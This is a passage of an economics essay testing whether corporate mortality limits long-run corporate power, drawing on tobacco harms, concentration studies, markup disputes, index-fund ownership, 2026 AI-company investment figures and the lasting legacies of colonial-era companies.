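Cigarettes are the hardest test for the premise because they combine addiction, deception and harm to bystanders in a product that people buy legally and apparently by choice. Tobacco kills more than 7 million people a year, including more than 1.6 million non-smokers who breathed other people's smoke, according to the World Health Organization (WHO) fact sheet *Tobacco and nicotine* (2026). It kills up to half of all users who do not quit, according to *FCTC 2030*, a WHO page about the international tobacco treaty.

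Some smokers probably do value cigarettes more than the money they spend on them, and a defender of the premise can point out that smokers enjoy smoking and have heard about the risks. But WHO reports that, on average, over 60% of smokers in the countries it surveyed intend to quit, and that counselling and medication can more than double the chance of success. If someone wants to quit and would be much more likely to succeed with help, their buying another packet is weak evidence that it does them any good. Many smokers also started young, and nicotine is especially addictive for adolescents.

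The deaths of non-smokers do not depend on that argument. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids (2026) puts world production at 6 trillion cigarettes, which is roughly a year's output. With the 1.6 million deaths from second-hand smoke, that is one death for every 3.75 million cigarettes, or about 190,000 packets of twenty. If a life is worth $1 million, less than a tenth of what US agencies assume when they weigh safety rules, the harm to bystanders alone is about $5 a packet. Including smokers' deaths raises it to about $23. These figures are rough, because today's deaths come largely from past smoking and some come from other tobacco products, but they are large compared with the few dollars a packet costs in much of the world.

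Some tobacco companies have lasted more than a century. British American Tobacco dates from 1902. Imperial Tobacco, now called Imperial Brands, dates from 1901, although the conglomerate Hanson owned it for ten years until 1996. In 2015 Reynolds American bought Lorillard, which traced its history to 1760. Two years later British American Tobacco took full control of Reynolds, and with it Lorillard's best-selling brand, Newport. These examples show that a company can outlive any of its customers while selling something that kills a large share of them, but because they are well-known survivors, they don't show that tobacco companies live longer than others.

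Creative destruction did not protect people from cigarettes either, because cigarettes were partly a product of it. In the 1880s the American manufacturer James Duke adopted a machine that rolled cigarettes far faster than people could by hand. Cheap cigarettes then displaced much of the older trade in chewing tobacco and pipes, which was the kind of competition Schumpeter described. Cigarettes won because buyers preferred them and they cost little to make. The harm they did to buyers' lungs decades later did not affect the outcome.

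Tobacco companies are losing customers, but slowly. Daily Sabah's *1 in 5 adults still smoke despite global drop, WHO warns* reports that the number of tobacco users fell from 1.38 billion in 2000 to 1.2 billion in 2024. At that rate, the number would take about 120 years to halve. The share of people who use tobacco has fallen considerably faster, because the world's population grew over the same period. Hirschman's point about swapping suppliers also applies, since a smoker who changes brands leaves one company without escaping the harm.

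### Liability, reputation and regulation

Societies have ways of correcting such cases. Victims can sue, the public can avoid a company with a bad reputation, and governments can tax or ban what it does. Of these, only reputation is the kind of market force the premise requires, because it works through people's decisions about whom to deal with. Courts and governments can act against a company even if all its customers are satisfied.

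Reputation seems to do little to protect outsiders. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) examined how the market value of companies changed when news came out that they had broken environmental laws. The companies lost significant value, but about as much as their fines and clean-up costs would explain. This suggests that investors did not expect them to lose much trade.

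Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis and got the same result. They also found no significant reputational penalty on average in newer data. Wehrly worked on both papers, so the second is not a fully independent check. By contrast, Karpoff and Lott found in 1993 that most of the losses to companies caught in fraud were reputational. The likely reason for the difference is that people avoid a firm that might cheat them, but need not avoid one that poisons a river somewhere else.

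Liability can work in principle. If the firm in the worked example had to pay bystanders the full 5, its costs would rise to 11, more than the product is worth to anyone, and it would have to close. If it pays only a share q of the harm, its cost is 6 + 5q, so it survives at any q up to 0.8 as long as buyers will pay 10. To close it, courts would have to make it pay for more than four-fifths of the harm, which is difficult when victims are hard to identify or cannot prove what made them ill. Limited liability also caps what victims can collect.

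In 1998 the largest American cigarette companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years, mainly to settle claims for the cost of treating sick smokers. They raised their prices and stayed in business. Higher prices benefit public health by discouraging smoking, but they also meant that addicted customers largely funded the payments.

WHO considers taxes the most cost-effective way to reduce tobacco use, and says that countries have raised them while keeping smuggling under control. Advertising bans and warnings on packets also help. Of these measures, warnings fit the premise best, because they correct what buyers believe and leave the choice to them. But companies usually put graphic warnings, such as a picture of a diseased lung, on packets only when the law requires it.

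How much protection people get therefore depends heavily on where they live. Only 41 countries, with 12% of the world's population, tax tobacco at the level WHO recommends, at least 75% of the retail price. Since 2022, only three countries have raised their taxes to that level, while 134 have failed to make cigarettes less affordable, according to the Pan American Health Organization's *Tobacco control efforts protect 6.1 billion people*. About 80% of tobacco users live in low- and middle-income countries, which WHO's *Tobacco* describes as frequent targets of the industry's marketing and political interference.

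## Concentrated economic power when the companies at the top change

When customers or courts bring a company down, someone else usually takes over its business. Death rates cannot test the reply's third premise, that a company's power disperses when it dies, because they count the companies that die but don't track what happens to their business.

A company, a ranking of companies, the level of concentration and a group of owners can each last while the others change. A company can survive after losing its place in the ranking, as 33 of Hannah's industrial giants did. Concentration is the share of assets, sales or profits that the largest companies hold, and it can stay the same even if every company in the ranking is replaced. Owners can outlast their companies by selling one and buying another.

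### Five firms over forty years

Suppose five firms of equal size hold 80% of an industry. Each year, each firm has a 7% chance of losing its place to a newcomer, which takes over its whole share. A given firm then has about a 5% chance (0.93^40) of still being in place after 40 years. Around 14 newcomers (5 × 0.07 × 40) will have reached the top in that time, but the five largest firms will have held 80% of the industry throughout.

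An investor who owns 20% of each of the five companies could keep 16% of the industry, even as the top five change, by buying the same stake in each newcomer. The investor would have to be able to afford this, because shares in a displaced company lose much of their value.

| What might last | After 40 years |
|---|---|
| A given firm's place among the five | About a 5% chance |
| At least one of the original five | About a 25% chance |
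| The share that the five largest firms hold | 80% |
| The investor's holding | 16% of the industry |

The dispersal premise requires each departing firm's share to scatter among many small rivals instead. In that case, the original five would hold about 4% of the industry on average after 40 years, and no new group of large firms would have replaced them.

The largest American companies look more like the first case. Germán Gutiérrez and Thomas Philippon tracked the top twenty companies in the US stock market each year from 1960. AT&T, General Motors and DuPont stood out until the 1980s, and Microsoft, Apple and Google came later. According to the American Economic Association, the group's footprint on the economy stayed about the same for sixty years. *Fading Stars* (Gutiérrez and Philippon, 2019) reports that these companies became more profitable but not more productive. Their contribution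 to American productivity growth fell from about 0.72 percentage points a year before 2000 to 0.43 afterwards.

### A century of American tax records

Concentration has risen among a much broader group of companies. Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024), in *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, digitised US tax statistics for 1918 to 2018. The tax authority sorted corporations into size bands and published the number of companies in each band with their combined assets, sales or profits, but no figures for individual companies.

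The simplest way to estimate the top 1%'s share of corporate assets is to add up the assets in each size band, starting with the largest companies, until the bands cover 1% of all companies. The United States had about 463,000 corporations in 1930, so the top 1% was about 4,630 companies. If the highest bands held 4,000 companies and the next band held 1,260, the remaining 630 would be half of that next band, so the total would include half of its assets.

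Kwon and colleagues mainly used a more refined method, generalised Pareto interpolation. At each boundary between bands, they divided the average size of all companies above the boundary by the boundary. If companies with more than $10 million average $40 million, the ratio is 4. They then fitted a smooth curve through these ratios to estimate company sizes between boundaries. The choice of method hardly matters, since the series the methods produce for the top 1% have a correlation above 0.99.

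| Measure | Group | Earlier share | Later share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | Top 1% of corporations | 70% (1931) | 97% (2018) |
| Assets | Top 0.1% of corporations | 47% (early 1930s) | 88% (2018) |
| Sales | Top 1% of corporations | 60% (1959) | 80% (2018) |
| Net income | Top 1% of corporations | 60% (1918) | 79% (1974) |

Concentration rose mostly before the 1970s in manufacturing and mining, and mostly after that in services and trade. In retail and wholesale trade, the top 1% of companies held an average of 54% of assets in the 1970s and 86% in the 2010s. Chicago Booth, the business school where Ma teaches, reports that the researchers think economies of scale are the main cause. Concentration in an industry tended to rise when research and information technology made up more of its investment. If they are right, the premise is doubtful, because when technology favours large firms,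 a giant that fails will tend to be replaced by another.

### What the tax records leave open

However, the number of companies in the top 1% grows as the total does. There were about 5.8 million corporations by 2010, so the top 0.1% had grown from roughly 460 companies to 5,800. To check whether this explains their result, Kwon and colleagues also measured the share of a fixed number of companies, the largest 5,000, and found that it rose too. But they note that studies of only the top twenty or so find weaker trends, which fits what Gutiérrez and Philippon found. Medium-sized companies have lost share to several thousand large ones, which are hard to see as a single power.

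Workers are also less concentrated than assets. The top 1% of firms by employment had 55% of employees in 1979 and around 60% in the 2010s.

Concentration also differs from market power. Kwon and colleagues stress that a concentrated industry can be more or less competitive than a fragmented one, and they found no long-run trend in profitability that matched the trend in concentration. Profits as a share of sales collapsed in the Great Depression, recovered in the 1940s, declined until the 1980s and then rose slightly.

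National concentration can rise while local markets become more competitive. Suppose ten towns each have one bakery, each owned by a different company. Three of the companies then expand to all ten towns, and the other seven close. The country now has three bakery companies instead of ten, but each town has three bakeries instead of one.

Something like this may have happened in the United States. Marginal Revolution's *Concentration in product markets* (2021) quotes a working paper by Benkard, Yurukoglu and Zhang, who found that concentration within narrow product markets had fallen since 1994, and rose only when they combined these markets into broad sectors. They suggest that efficient firms have been moving into one another's home markets. Even so, they classed 42.2% of the industries they studied as highly concentrated. ITIF's *The Myth of Declining Competition* (2026), from a think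 tank whose donors include large technology companies, reports that counting net imports tends to make industrial categories look much less concentrated.

These findings support the second premise more than the third. A shopper with three bakeries nearby can take her business elsewhere more easily than before, so each bakery has to treat her better. But the three national companies have far more money, staff and land than the ten local ones had, and those resources are the right measure for someone worried about long-run corporate power.

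### The dispute over markups

Economists often measure market power by the markup, the amount by which a product's price exceeds the cost of making one more unit. De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger (2020), in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, estimated that the average markup of listed American companies rose from 21% in 1980 to 61% in 2016. Companies do not publish the cost of one more unit, so they inferred it from the accounts with a formula:

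price ÷ marginal cost = θ × (sales ÷ cost of goods sold)

Here θ is the percentage by which output rises when a firm uses 1% more of the inputs in the cost of goods sold, such as materials and production labour. If θ is 0.85 and the firm spends $70 on these inputs for every $100 of sales, the ratio is 1.21, a markup of 21%. If spending falls to $53, the markup rises to about 60%.

De Loecker and colleagues found that the median markup did not change. The average rose because companies with high markups raised them further and took a larger share of sales. They also estimated that the average profit rate rose from about 1% to 8%, so the higher markups did more than cover higher overheads. The tax records show flat profitability, but they cover all corporations and define profit differently. The starting year also affects the comparison, because profits were near a low point in 1980.

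Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2026), in a comment on *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, reran the analysis and found that the original code left out 27% of the available observations, an exclusion not disclosed in the article. Most of these observations came from companies that did not report selling and administrative expenses separately, including Ford, Delta and UPS. With these companies included, markups rose more slowly until 2008, and the later jump came almost entirely from finance and insurance. Without that sector, the average markup rose from just under 30% in the mid-1980s to only about 35% in 2016.

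The formula works badly for banks and insurers because the database counts the interest they receive as sales but usually does not count the interest they pay as a cost of goods sold. Under this formula, the estimated markup of Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, rose from 267% in 2011 to 2,130% in 2016.

De Loecker and colleagues replied that odd figures from some drug companies were distorting the new estimates. Benkard and colleagues then removed the whole drug industry and got much the same result. This answers the objection convincingly and leaves the claim of a dramatic, economy-wide rise in markups in doubt, but it does not show that market power has stayed the same. Baker and Scott Morton argue that it has grown, citing several kinds of evidence with different weaknesses. In *Industrial Organization and The Rise of Market Power*, Miller (2024) reviewed long-run studies of particular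 industries and concluded that technology mattered a great deal and that the studies did not point to weak enforcement of competition law.

Both sides agree that sales shifted from companies with low markups to companies with high ones, even in the fuller data, and this is the finding most relevant to dispersal. Benkard and colleagues found that, outside finance, the average existing company's markup fell, but this shift more than offset the decline.

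### How often leaders lose their place

Leading American companies may also have become harder to displace. *Declining Industrial Disruption* (Bessen, Denk and colleagues, 2021) measured the chance that one of the four largest firms in an industry would drop out of the top four within four years. According to Michel's summary, that chance rose until 2000 and then fell sharply, with a similar pattern among the hundred largest firms.

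A small change in a firm's yearly risk of losing its place makes a large difference over decades. If that risk fell from 7% to 4% in the five-firm example, a given firm's chance of keeping its place for 40 years would rise from about 5% to about 20%. The top five firms' combined share would still be 80%. Slower turnover weakens the argument that companies soon lose their position, but it does not affect whether power disperses when they do.

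Bessen and colleagues believe that software large firms build for their own use caused most of the decline in turnover. Walmart and Amazon, for example, use such software to manage stock and deliver faster. The gap in software investment between the leaders and the next tier grew rapidly, while the gaps in mergers, research spending and lobbying did not change at the same time as turnover.

Another explanation is that knowledge now spreads more slowly from leading firms to the rest. Akcigit and Ates reached this conclusion in *What Happened to U.S. Business Dynamism?* by using a model of competing firms to compare possible causes. They also found that patents have become more concentrated among the companies that already hold the most. The two explanations are compatible, since a competitor cannot easily copy software that never leaves the company.

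Covarrubias, Gutiérrez and Philippon, in *From Good to Bad Concentration*, found that US concentration came with tougher price competition and rising productivity among leaders in the 1990s, but with higher prices, lower investment and more entrenched leaders after 2000. Europe seems to have changed less. An OECD working paper, *Some facts on business dynamism among market leaders*, covers 15 European countries from 2000 to 2019 and finds that leaders remained about as open to challenge overall, though with some signs of decline.

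### What shareholders keep when a company dies

A bankrupt company has to pay its lenders before its shareholders, who often get nothing. Takeovers are a far more common way for a listed company to disappear, and shareholders in the company being bought usually do well. In *New Evidence and Perspectives on Mergers* (2001), Andrade, Mitchell and Stafford examined about 3,700 American mergers between 1973 and 1998. Over the three days around the announcement, shares in the company being bought rose by an average of 16% relative to what overall market movements would predict, while the buyer's shares barely moved.

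An owner can keep a stake in a business through two successive takeovers. When Reynolds American bought Lorillard, another tobacco company, Lorillard's shareholders received $50.50 in cash and 0.2909 of a Reynolds share for each share they held. British American Tobacco later bought the Reynolds shares it did not already own, paying $29.44 and 0.526 of one of its own shares for each. A Lorillard shareholder who kept the new shares each time still owned part of the same cigarette business, and had also received a good deal of cash.

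These mergers moved control of the business from Lorillard's managers to a larger company rather than dispersing it. The cash did let shareholders invest elsewhere. Whether this spreads power depends on who the shareholders are, and many of them are now the same few investment funds.

### Index funds and common ownership

An index fund buys shares in all the companies in a stock index, roughly in proportion to their market value. When a company drops out of the index, the fund sells its shares in that company and buys shares in the replacement, so it always owns part of whichever companies are at the top, much like the investor in the five-firm example.

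Three American firms, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, manage most of the money in such funds. In *The Specter of the Giant Three* (2019), the legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst calculated that the three firms' average combined stake in S&P 500 companies rose from 5.2% in 1998 to 20.5% in 2017. The firms cast about a quarter of the votes at these companies' shareholder meetings, a larger share than their stake, because many other shareholders do not vote.

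Economists worry that common ownership, in which the same investors hold shares in competing companies, may weaken competition. Suppose an airline could raise its profit by 2 by cutting fares, but the cut would reduce a rival's profit by 5. An investor who owns only the first airline wants the cut, but one who owns 5% of each airline would lose 0.15 from it and would prefer no cut.

In *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018), Azar, Schmalz and Tecu compared fares on American air routes as the overlap between the airlines' owners changed. They also used BlackRock's 2009 purchase of another large fund manager, which changed who owned the airlines for reasons unrelated to air travel. They estimated that common ownership raised fares by 3% to 7%.

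Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022) re-examined the airline data and reached the opposite conclusion. The measure of common ownership combines investors' stakes with the airlines' market shares, and they found that the link with fares came from the market shares. Kwon and colleagues also know of no strong evidence that companies with the same investors directly coordinate production. They add that most corporations are not listed on a stock exchange, so index funds cannot hold them. It is therefore unproven that common ownership raises prices, though the funds' stakes have clearly grown.

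### Whether owners share a will

Investors' stakes in every large company could become dangerous if, for example, the investors wanted the same thing and acted together to get it. Fund managers are poorly suited to this. They invest the money of millions of savers, who can withdraw it, and they earn very low fees, so they have little reason to spend much on running the companies whose shares they hold.

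But shareholders can act together when somebody brings them a proposal. In 2021 Engine No. 1, an investment firm with about 0.02% of ExxonMobil's shares, proposed new directors who would prepare the oil company for lower demand for fossil fuels. It won three of the twelve seats with votes from all three big fund managers. The effect on the business was limited, and two years later ExxonMobil agreed to buy another large oil producer for about $60 billion. The shareholders had agreed on a change of directors, which is much less than a common plan for the future.

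Shareholders have a common interest in profit, which can matter even if they never coordinate. If thousands of separate owners each reward managers for higher profits, companies may all move in the same direction without anyone planning it. Investors who own shares across the whole market have some reason to resist this, because they also own the companies that a flood or a financial crisis would damage. But that reason covers only harm that lowers the value of their shares, not what happens to people without savings or to people born long after the investors have sold.

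Some companies do have a single controlling owner. Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% of the votes at Meta, the parent of Facebook, with less than 15% of its shares, because his shares carry extra votes. He can make decisions that no coalition of index funds could agree on. But founders die, so whether this control lasts depends on how much voting power their heirs inherit and whether they keep it together.

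### Family wealth over six centuries

In *Intergenerational Mobility in the Very Long Run* (2021), the economists Guglielmo Barone and Sauro Mocetti took the earnings and wealth that households in Florence reported in a 1427 tax survey, averaged them by surname, and compared them with the incomes of Florentine taxpayers who had the same surnames in 2011.

They estimated an earnings elasticity of about 0.04. If one surname group earned twice as much as another in 1427, then nearly six centuries later people with that surname earned about 3% more. People whose surname belonged to a family at the 90th percentile of earnings in 1427 earn about 5% more today than those whose surname belonged to a family at the 10th, and they have over 10% more property wealth.

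These effects are small, but much larger than you would expect from a simple calculation. If each generation passed on half of its relative advantage, independently of earlier generations, the elasticity after about 20 generations would be 0.5^20, or roughly one in a million. For the elasticity to be 0.04, each generation would have to pass on about 85%.

Surnames are an imperfect guide to descent because many people who share one are unrelated, which would tend to make persistence look weaker than it is. The study also misses families that left Florence or died out, though Barone and Mocetti tested for bias from families' different survival rates and their results held. An advantage of 5% or 10% is a privilege, but it doesn't give anyone control of Florence. The Florentine evidence supports the view that wealth lasts longer than companies, while concentrated family power mostly fades.

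A family can slow the breakup of its fortune by placing it in an organisation, which has no heirs to divide it among. In Sweden, the Wallenberg family founded a bank in 1856 and later put much of its wealth in foundations. These control about half the votes in Investor AB, which has large stakes in Ericsson, ABB and other industrial firms. The family's fifth generation is still in charge, partly because of the corporate form.

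### AI companies and their owners in 2026

The tax series ends in 2018, before the rise of companies that sell AI to the public. Kwon and colleagues suggest that AI might make large companies easier to manage, or strengthen markets in which the winner takes almost everything. They also think later technology could favour coordination among many smaller producers.

Investment in AI is heavily concentrated so far. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, reported that the four companies planned to spend 77% more on buildings and equipment than in 2025. The $725 billion is more than 2% of the annual output of the United States, although some of it is spent abroad and not all of it goes to AI. The figure combines the companies' plans, which auditors do not check, and Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent, later raised theirs.

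The best-known AI developers are much younger. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, 2026) relies on unnamed sources, and *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, 2026) relies on a single unnamed source. Both revenue figures are unaudited and project a full year's revenue from recent sales. Even if they are right, the two companies' combined revenue is about a fifth of Walmart's, which is around $700 billion a year.

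Investors expect AI companies to become much larger. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was seeking new money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, compared with $852 billion in March. The $1.4 trillion figure is an asking price and could fall quickly.

Two newcomers, OpenAI and Anthropic, have come close to the top of the ranking within about a decade, as Schumpeter would have expected, but older giants own part of both. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after a reorganisation in October 2025, and court documents showed that Google owned about 14% of Anthropic earlier that year. Later funding rounds may have reduced these stakes. If OpenAI eventually took Microsoft's place among the largest companies, Microsoft's shareholders would still own part of OpenAI through Microsoft's stake.

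## Effects that outlast the company that caused them

When one tobacco company buys another, the shareholders can keep part of the business. A company can also leave behind something that lasts without anyone owning it. In 1873 the American gunmaker E. Remington and Sons took on a new typewriter whose top row of letters began with QWERTY. Its inventor had arranged the keys so that the metal typing bars would jam less often. In 1886 the firm sold its typewriter business and went bankrupt, but most English keyboards still have the same top row.

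The reply's fourth premise, that only lasting power threatens the long-run future, is false if a company can do permanent damage before it disappears.

### Four ways for an effect to last

The economist Brian Arthur imagined an island where cars have just arrived and nobody cares which side of the road to drive on (*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, 1983). If a few more drivers happen to choose the right, others follow to avoid collisions, and soon everyone drives on the right. This is an example of path dependence, in which early events shape later ones.

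The side of the road a country drives on is an example of lock-in. A driver who switches sides alone will crash, so paying individual drivers a little to switch would achieve nothing. But lock-in can end, as it did when Sweden moved all its traffic from the left to the right on one Sunday morning in September 1967, after four years of preparation.

Persistence means only that an effect fades slowly. A town that loses its main employer may stay poorer than its neighbours for thirty years, even though nothing blocks its recovery and the gap shrinks every year. At the other extreme, an effect is physically irreversible when nobody has the means to restore what was lost, even if everyone agrees to try. The usual example is the extinction of a species.

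### How a small lead becomes permanent

Arthur's model shows how lock-in can happen without anyone intending it. Two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order, and each must immediately choose one and keep it. Half of the buyers naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each technology improves as more people use it, which economists call increasing returns.

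Suppose that a buyer's preferred technology is worth 10 to them and the other is worth 5, and that every earlier user adds 2 to a technology's value. If A already has a users and B has b users, the payoffs are:

| Buyer | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers A | 10 + 2a | 5 + 2b |
| Prefers B | 5 + 2a | 10 + 2b |

Someone who prefers B will still buy A if 5 + 2a is greater than 10 + 2b, which happens when A leads by more than 2.5 users. In practice that means a lead of three. Here is one possible run:

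| Arrival | Prefers | Buys | Users of A | Users of B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | B | B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | A | A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | A | A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | B | B | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | A | A | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | A | A | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 8 | B | A | 6 | 2 | 4 |

The eighth buyer prefers B but buys A, because A is worth 15 to them and B only 14. This makes A even more attractive, so everyone who arrives later will buy A too. But if the same eight people had come in a different order, with the three who prefer B first, B would have led by three and the other five would have bought B despite preferring A.

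In *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, the lead is a random walk, moving up or down by one with equal probability until one side is three ahead and wins. Technology A starts with a one-in-two chance of winning. If the first buyer chooses A, its chance rises to two in three, and a lead of two raises it to five in six. The contest ends after nine buyers on average.

Changing the outcome later is expensive. If A leads by 50 users, it is worth 95 more than B even to a buyer who prefers B, so a subsidy of 10 for B would have no effect. This happens only with increasing returns. If earlier users made no difference, each technology would end up with about half the market. If earlier users made a technology less attractive, as when hydroelectric companies use up the best sites for dams, buyers would move towards whichever technology was behind.

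In the model, Arthur assumed that anyone could use either technology, so other firms could keep making A after its first maker closed, as they did with the QWERTY typewriter.

### How often markets lock in something worse

Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, argued that the winning technology need not be the better one. In one of his examples, all buyers are alike, and the first gets a payoff of 10 from technology A but only 4 from technology B. That buyer chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the next buyer, and so on. But B improves faster with use, and with more than thirty users it would have served everyone better.

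Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, object that this requires buyers to know little beyond today's payoffs. If buyers knew that B would be better for a large group, and that the group would be large, they could all choose B from the start. Even if only one investor knew this, she could buy the rights to B, sell it cheaply to early users and recover the money from later ones.

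They also distinguish three kinds of path dependence: the kind that does no harm, choices that people regret only in hindsight, and errors that somebody could have avoided with the knowledge of the time. They count only the avoidable errors as market failures, and think these are very hard to prove. For example, many people remember Sony's Betamax as a better videotape format than VHS. Sony had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years, until RCA brought out a VHS machine in 1977 that could record for four hours. Within months VHS was outselling Betamax. Buyers wanted longer recordings and changed formats to get them, so Sony's early lead had not locked them in.

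Liebowitz and Margolis also dispute the best-known case, the claim that QWERTY is much worse than a later keyboard that typists could learn at little cost. In a later encyclopedia entry, Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) concluded that claims of lock-in to inferior options had no empirical support in private markets, but that less was known about lock-in outside markets.

Their objection is convincing for consumer products, whose buyers suffer most of the consequences of a bad choice and so have good reason to avoid one. It is much less reassuring about long-run threats, where most of the harm could fall on people not yet born. Their standard also excludes the worst outcomes. They would not call a disaster inefficient if nobody recognised the danger in time, or if no feasible action could now reverse it.

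### Two regions that companies once ran

Economists have measured the long-run effects of companies on places by comparing people on either side of an old boundary. This method, a geographic regression discontinuity, assumes that the land and people just inside the line were much like those just outside it before the company came. If living standards change abruptly at the line today, the company is a likely cause.

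Lowes and Montero applied the method to the Congo Free State in *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule*. They studied the territory of Abir, the rubber company whose guards took villagers hostage, and that of Anversoise, a similar company to its north. Each man had to deliver about 4 kilograms of dried rubber every two weeks, which in one area took around ten days of work. The contracts were for 30 and 50 years, but both companies left in 1906, after 14 years. They had nearly exhausted the wild rubber, and people in Europe were increasingly condemning their methods.

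The contracts defined the territories by river basins when Europeans had mapped little of the interior, and the boundaries match no present-day political border. Lowes and Montero used household surveys from 2007 and 2014, which covered the education of about 4,300 people within 100 kilometres of the boundaries. People just inside had about 1.4 fewer years of schooling than people just outside, in an area where the average was 5.1. They were also about 26% less wealthy, judging by what their households owned, and women and children were shorter for their age.

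River basins might differ from the surrounding land for other reasons, so Lowes and Montero repeated the comparison around the country's other major basins, and most showed smaller gaps. Migration is harder to rule out, because nobody recorded how many people fled during the rubber years. If the most capable people left, their departure would explain some of the gap, though the researchers estimate that a great many would have had to leave to explain all of it.

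The United Fruit Company, an American firm that grew bananas in part of Costa Rica from 1899 to 1984, had a quite different effect there. It was the only employer on its land. In *Multinationals, Monopsony and Local Development*, Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten (2020) compared households on either side of a stretch of the company's boundary that a government decree had redrawn in 1904 to settle a dispute. The land was similar on both sides. In 1973 households on the company's side were 26% less likely to be poor than those on the other side, and about three decades later 63% of the gap had closed.

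These estimates differ somewhat between versions of the paper. In a June 2020 draft, Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten (2020) put the initial difference at 29% and found that 56% of the gap had closed over four decades. If the gap closed at a steady rate, its half-life was about 21 to 34 years, two or three times that of a typical listed company. Even with the longer half-life, less than 2% of the gap would remain after two centuries.

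United Fruit survived under other names and still sells bananas as Chiquita, so the study measures what remains after a company leaves a place, not after it shuts down. The study also covers only one part of one country, so it leaves out, for example, the harm to Guatemala, where the company lobbied against the elected government that a US-backed coup overthrew in 1954.

### Why the two legacies differ

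Both companies dominated their areas, but United Fruit's workers could leave, and many did. Coffee growers paid relatively high wages at harvest time, and in some years of the early 1920s the company had to replace its whole workforce. Company reports recommended gardens, schools and entertainment to persuade workers with families to stay. The company spent more per pupil and per patient than the government did, sometimes twice as much, although its services were mainly for its own workers and their families.

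Villagers in the Congo who refused to collect rubber risked prison, whipping or death, and rubber companies used village censuses to stop people from leaving. Collecting wild rubber took little training or equipment, and boats could carry it out by river. The companies therefore had almost no reason to build anything that would be useful after they left.

Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten used a model of the Costa Rican economy to estimate how much workers' freedom to move mattered. In the model, United Fruit raised the country's welfare by 2.9%, but would have lowered it by 6% if workers had been half as mobile. *Multinationals, Monopsony, and Local Development*, the version of their paper published in *Econometrica* (Méndez and Van Patten 2022), again found that the company invested more where workers were more mobile.

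This fits the participation constraint, since people with a good outside option got schools, while those without one faced armed guards. But two cases cannot prove the point, because they also differ in the crop, how long the company stayed and how the state behaved.

The harmful legacy also seems to have lasted longer. Lowes and Montero found no sign that younger generations inside the old concessions were catching up. The companies had killed or replaced chiefs who resisted them, and village chiefs there are still 35 percentage points less likely to have been elected. They also do less to maintain roads and schools. A chief who answers to nobody can pass his position to his son, so this legacy can persist without the paid upkeep that schools and hospitals need.

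Lowes and Montero found that villagers from the old concessions trust one another more and share more. They suggest that this mutual help makes up for poor leadership but may also allow poor leadership to continue. If so, the situation is close to lock-in. But people can escape it by moving. Among children of migrants to one nearby town, those whose families came from inside the old concessions do about as well as those whose families came from outside.

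### Carbon dioxide

Carbon dioxide from a company's products can outlast the company, and electing better leaders won't remove it from the air. In 2013 the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated that between 15% and 40% of emitted carbon dioxide will stay in the atmosphere for more than a thousand years. The US Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil in 1911, but some of the carbon dioxide from its kerosene will still be warming the planet in the year 3000.

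In 2014 the researcher Richard Heede traced 63% of all industrial carbon dioxide and methane emissions between 1751 and 2010 to 90 producers of fossil fuels and cement. Fifty were investor-owned companies, and the other 40 were state-owned companies or states themselves. The two largest investor-owned companies, Chevron and ExxonMobil, each accounted for a little over 3% of the world total, including the output of companies they had absorbed. But most of these emissions came from customers burning the fuel, so producers share responsibility with drivers, power stations and the governments that allowed the trade.

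People can remove carbon dioxide from the air, but removing 500 billion tonnes, a little over half of what Heede attributed to the 90 producers, would cost $50 trillion even at an optimistic $100 a tonne. The excess carbon is therefore closer to lock-in than to physical irreversibility, but some of its consequences, such as species extinctions, are irreversible.

### Decades, centuries and forever

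These effects last for very different lengths of time, and bear little relation to how long the companies were involved.

| Effect | Company's involvement | Duration of the effect | Can people reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less poverty on United Fruit's land | 85 years | Decades | It is fading without any action |
| Poverty in the rubber concessions | 14 years | At least a century | Probably, with better local government |
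| The QWERTY keyboard | 13 years for Remington | About 150 years so far | Yes, if enough people switch |
| Carbon dioxide from fossil fuels | Often more than a century | Partly over 1,000 years | In principle, at enormous cost |
| The extinction of the dodo | About 70 years, with a gap | Permanent | No |

The dodo lived only on Mauritius, where the Dutch East India Company settled in 1638. The bird died out within decades, largely because of the rats, pigs and other animals that ships had brought. Its extinction has outlasted the company, which collapsed at the end of the eighteenth century.

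An effect can be permanent without being a long-run threat in the sense used here. The extinction of the dodo, for example, did not stop people from deciding their own future. No corporation has yet caused a permanent loss of human control over the future. Even the English East India Company, which came to govern much of India, eventually lost that power.

Some peoples have lost control of their societies to a company. In 1621 the Dutch East India Company conquered the Banda Islands, then the world's only source of nutmeg, and killed, enslaved or drove out most of the roughly 15,000 inhabitants. The survivors never regained the islands, even though the company was gone 180 years later.

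Four centuries without a worldwide catastrophe of this kind is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. If the chance of one were 0.75% a year, the probability of avoiding one for 400 years would be exp(−0.0075 × 400), or about 5%, which is unlikely but possible. The chance of one in the next century would then be about 53%. The true risk was probably far lower for most of the period, because no company had the means to cause such a catastrophe. For the same reason, the record provides little evidence about companies that might acquire the means.

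### A company that lasts ten years

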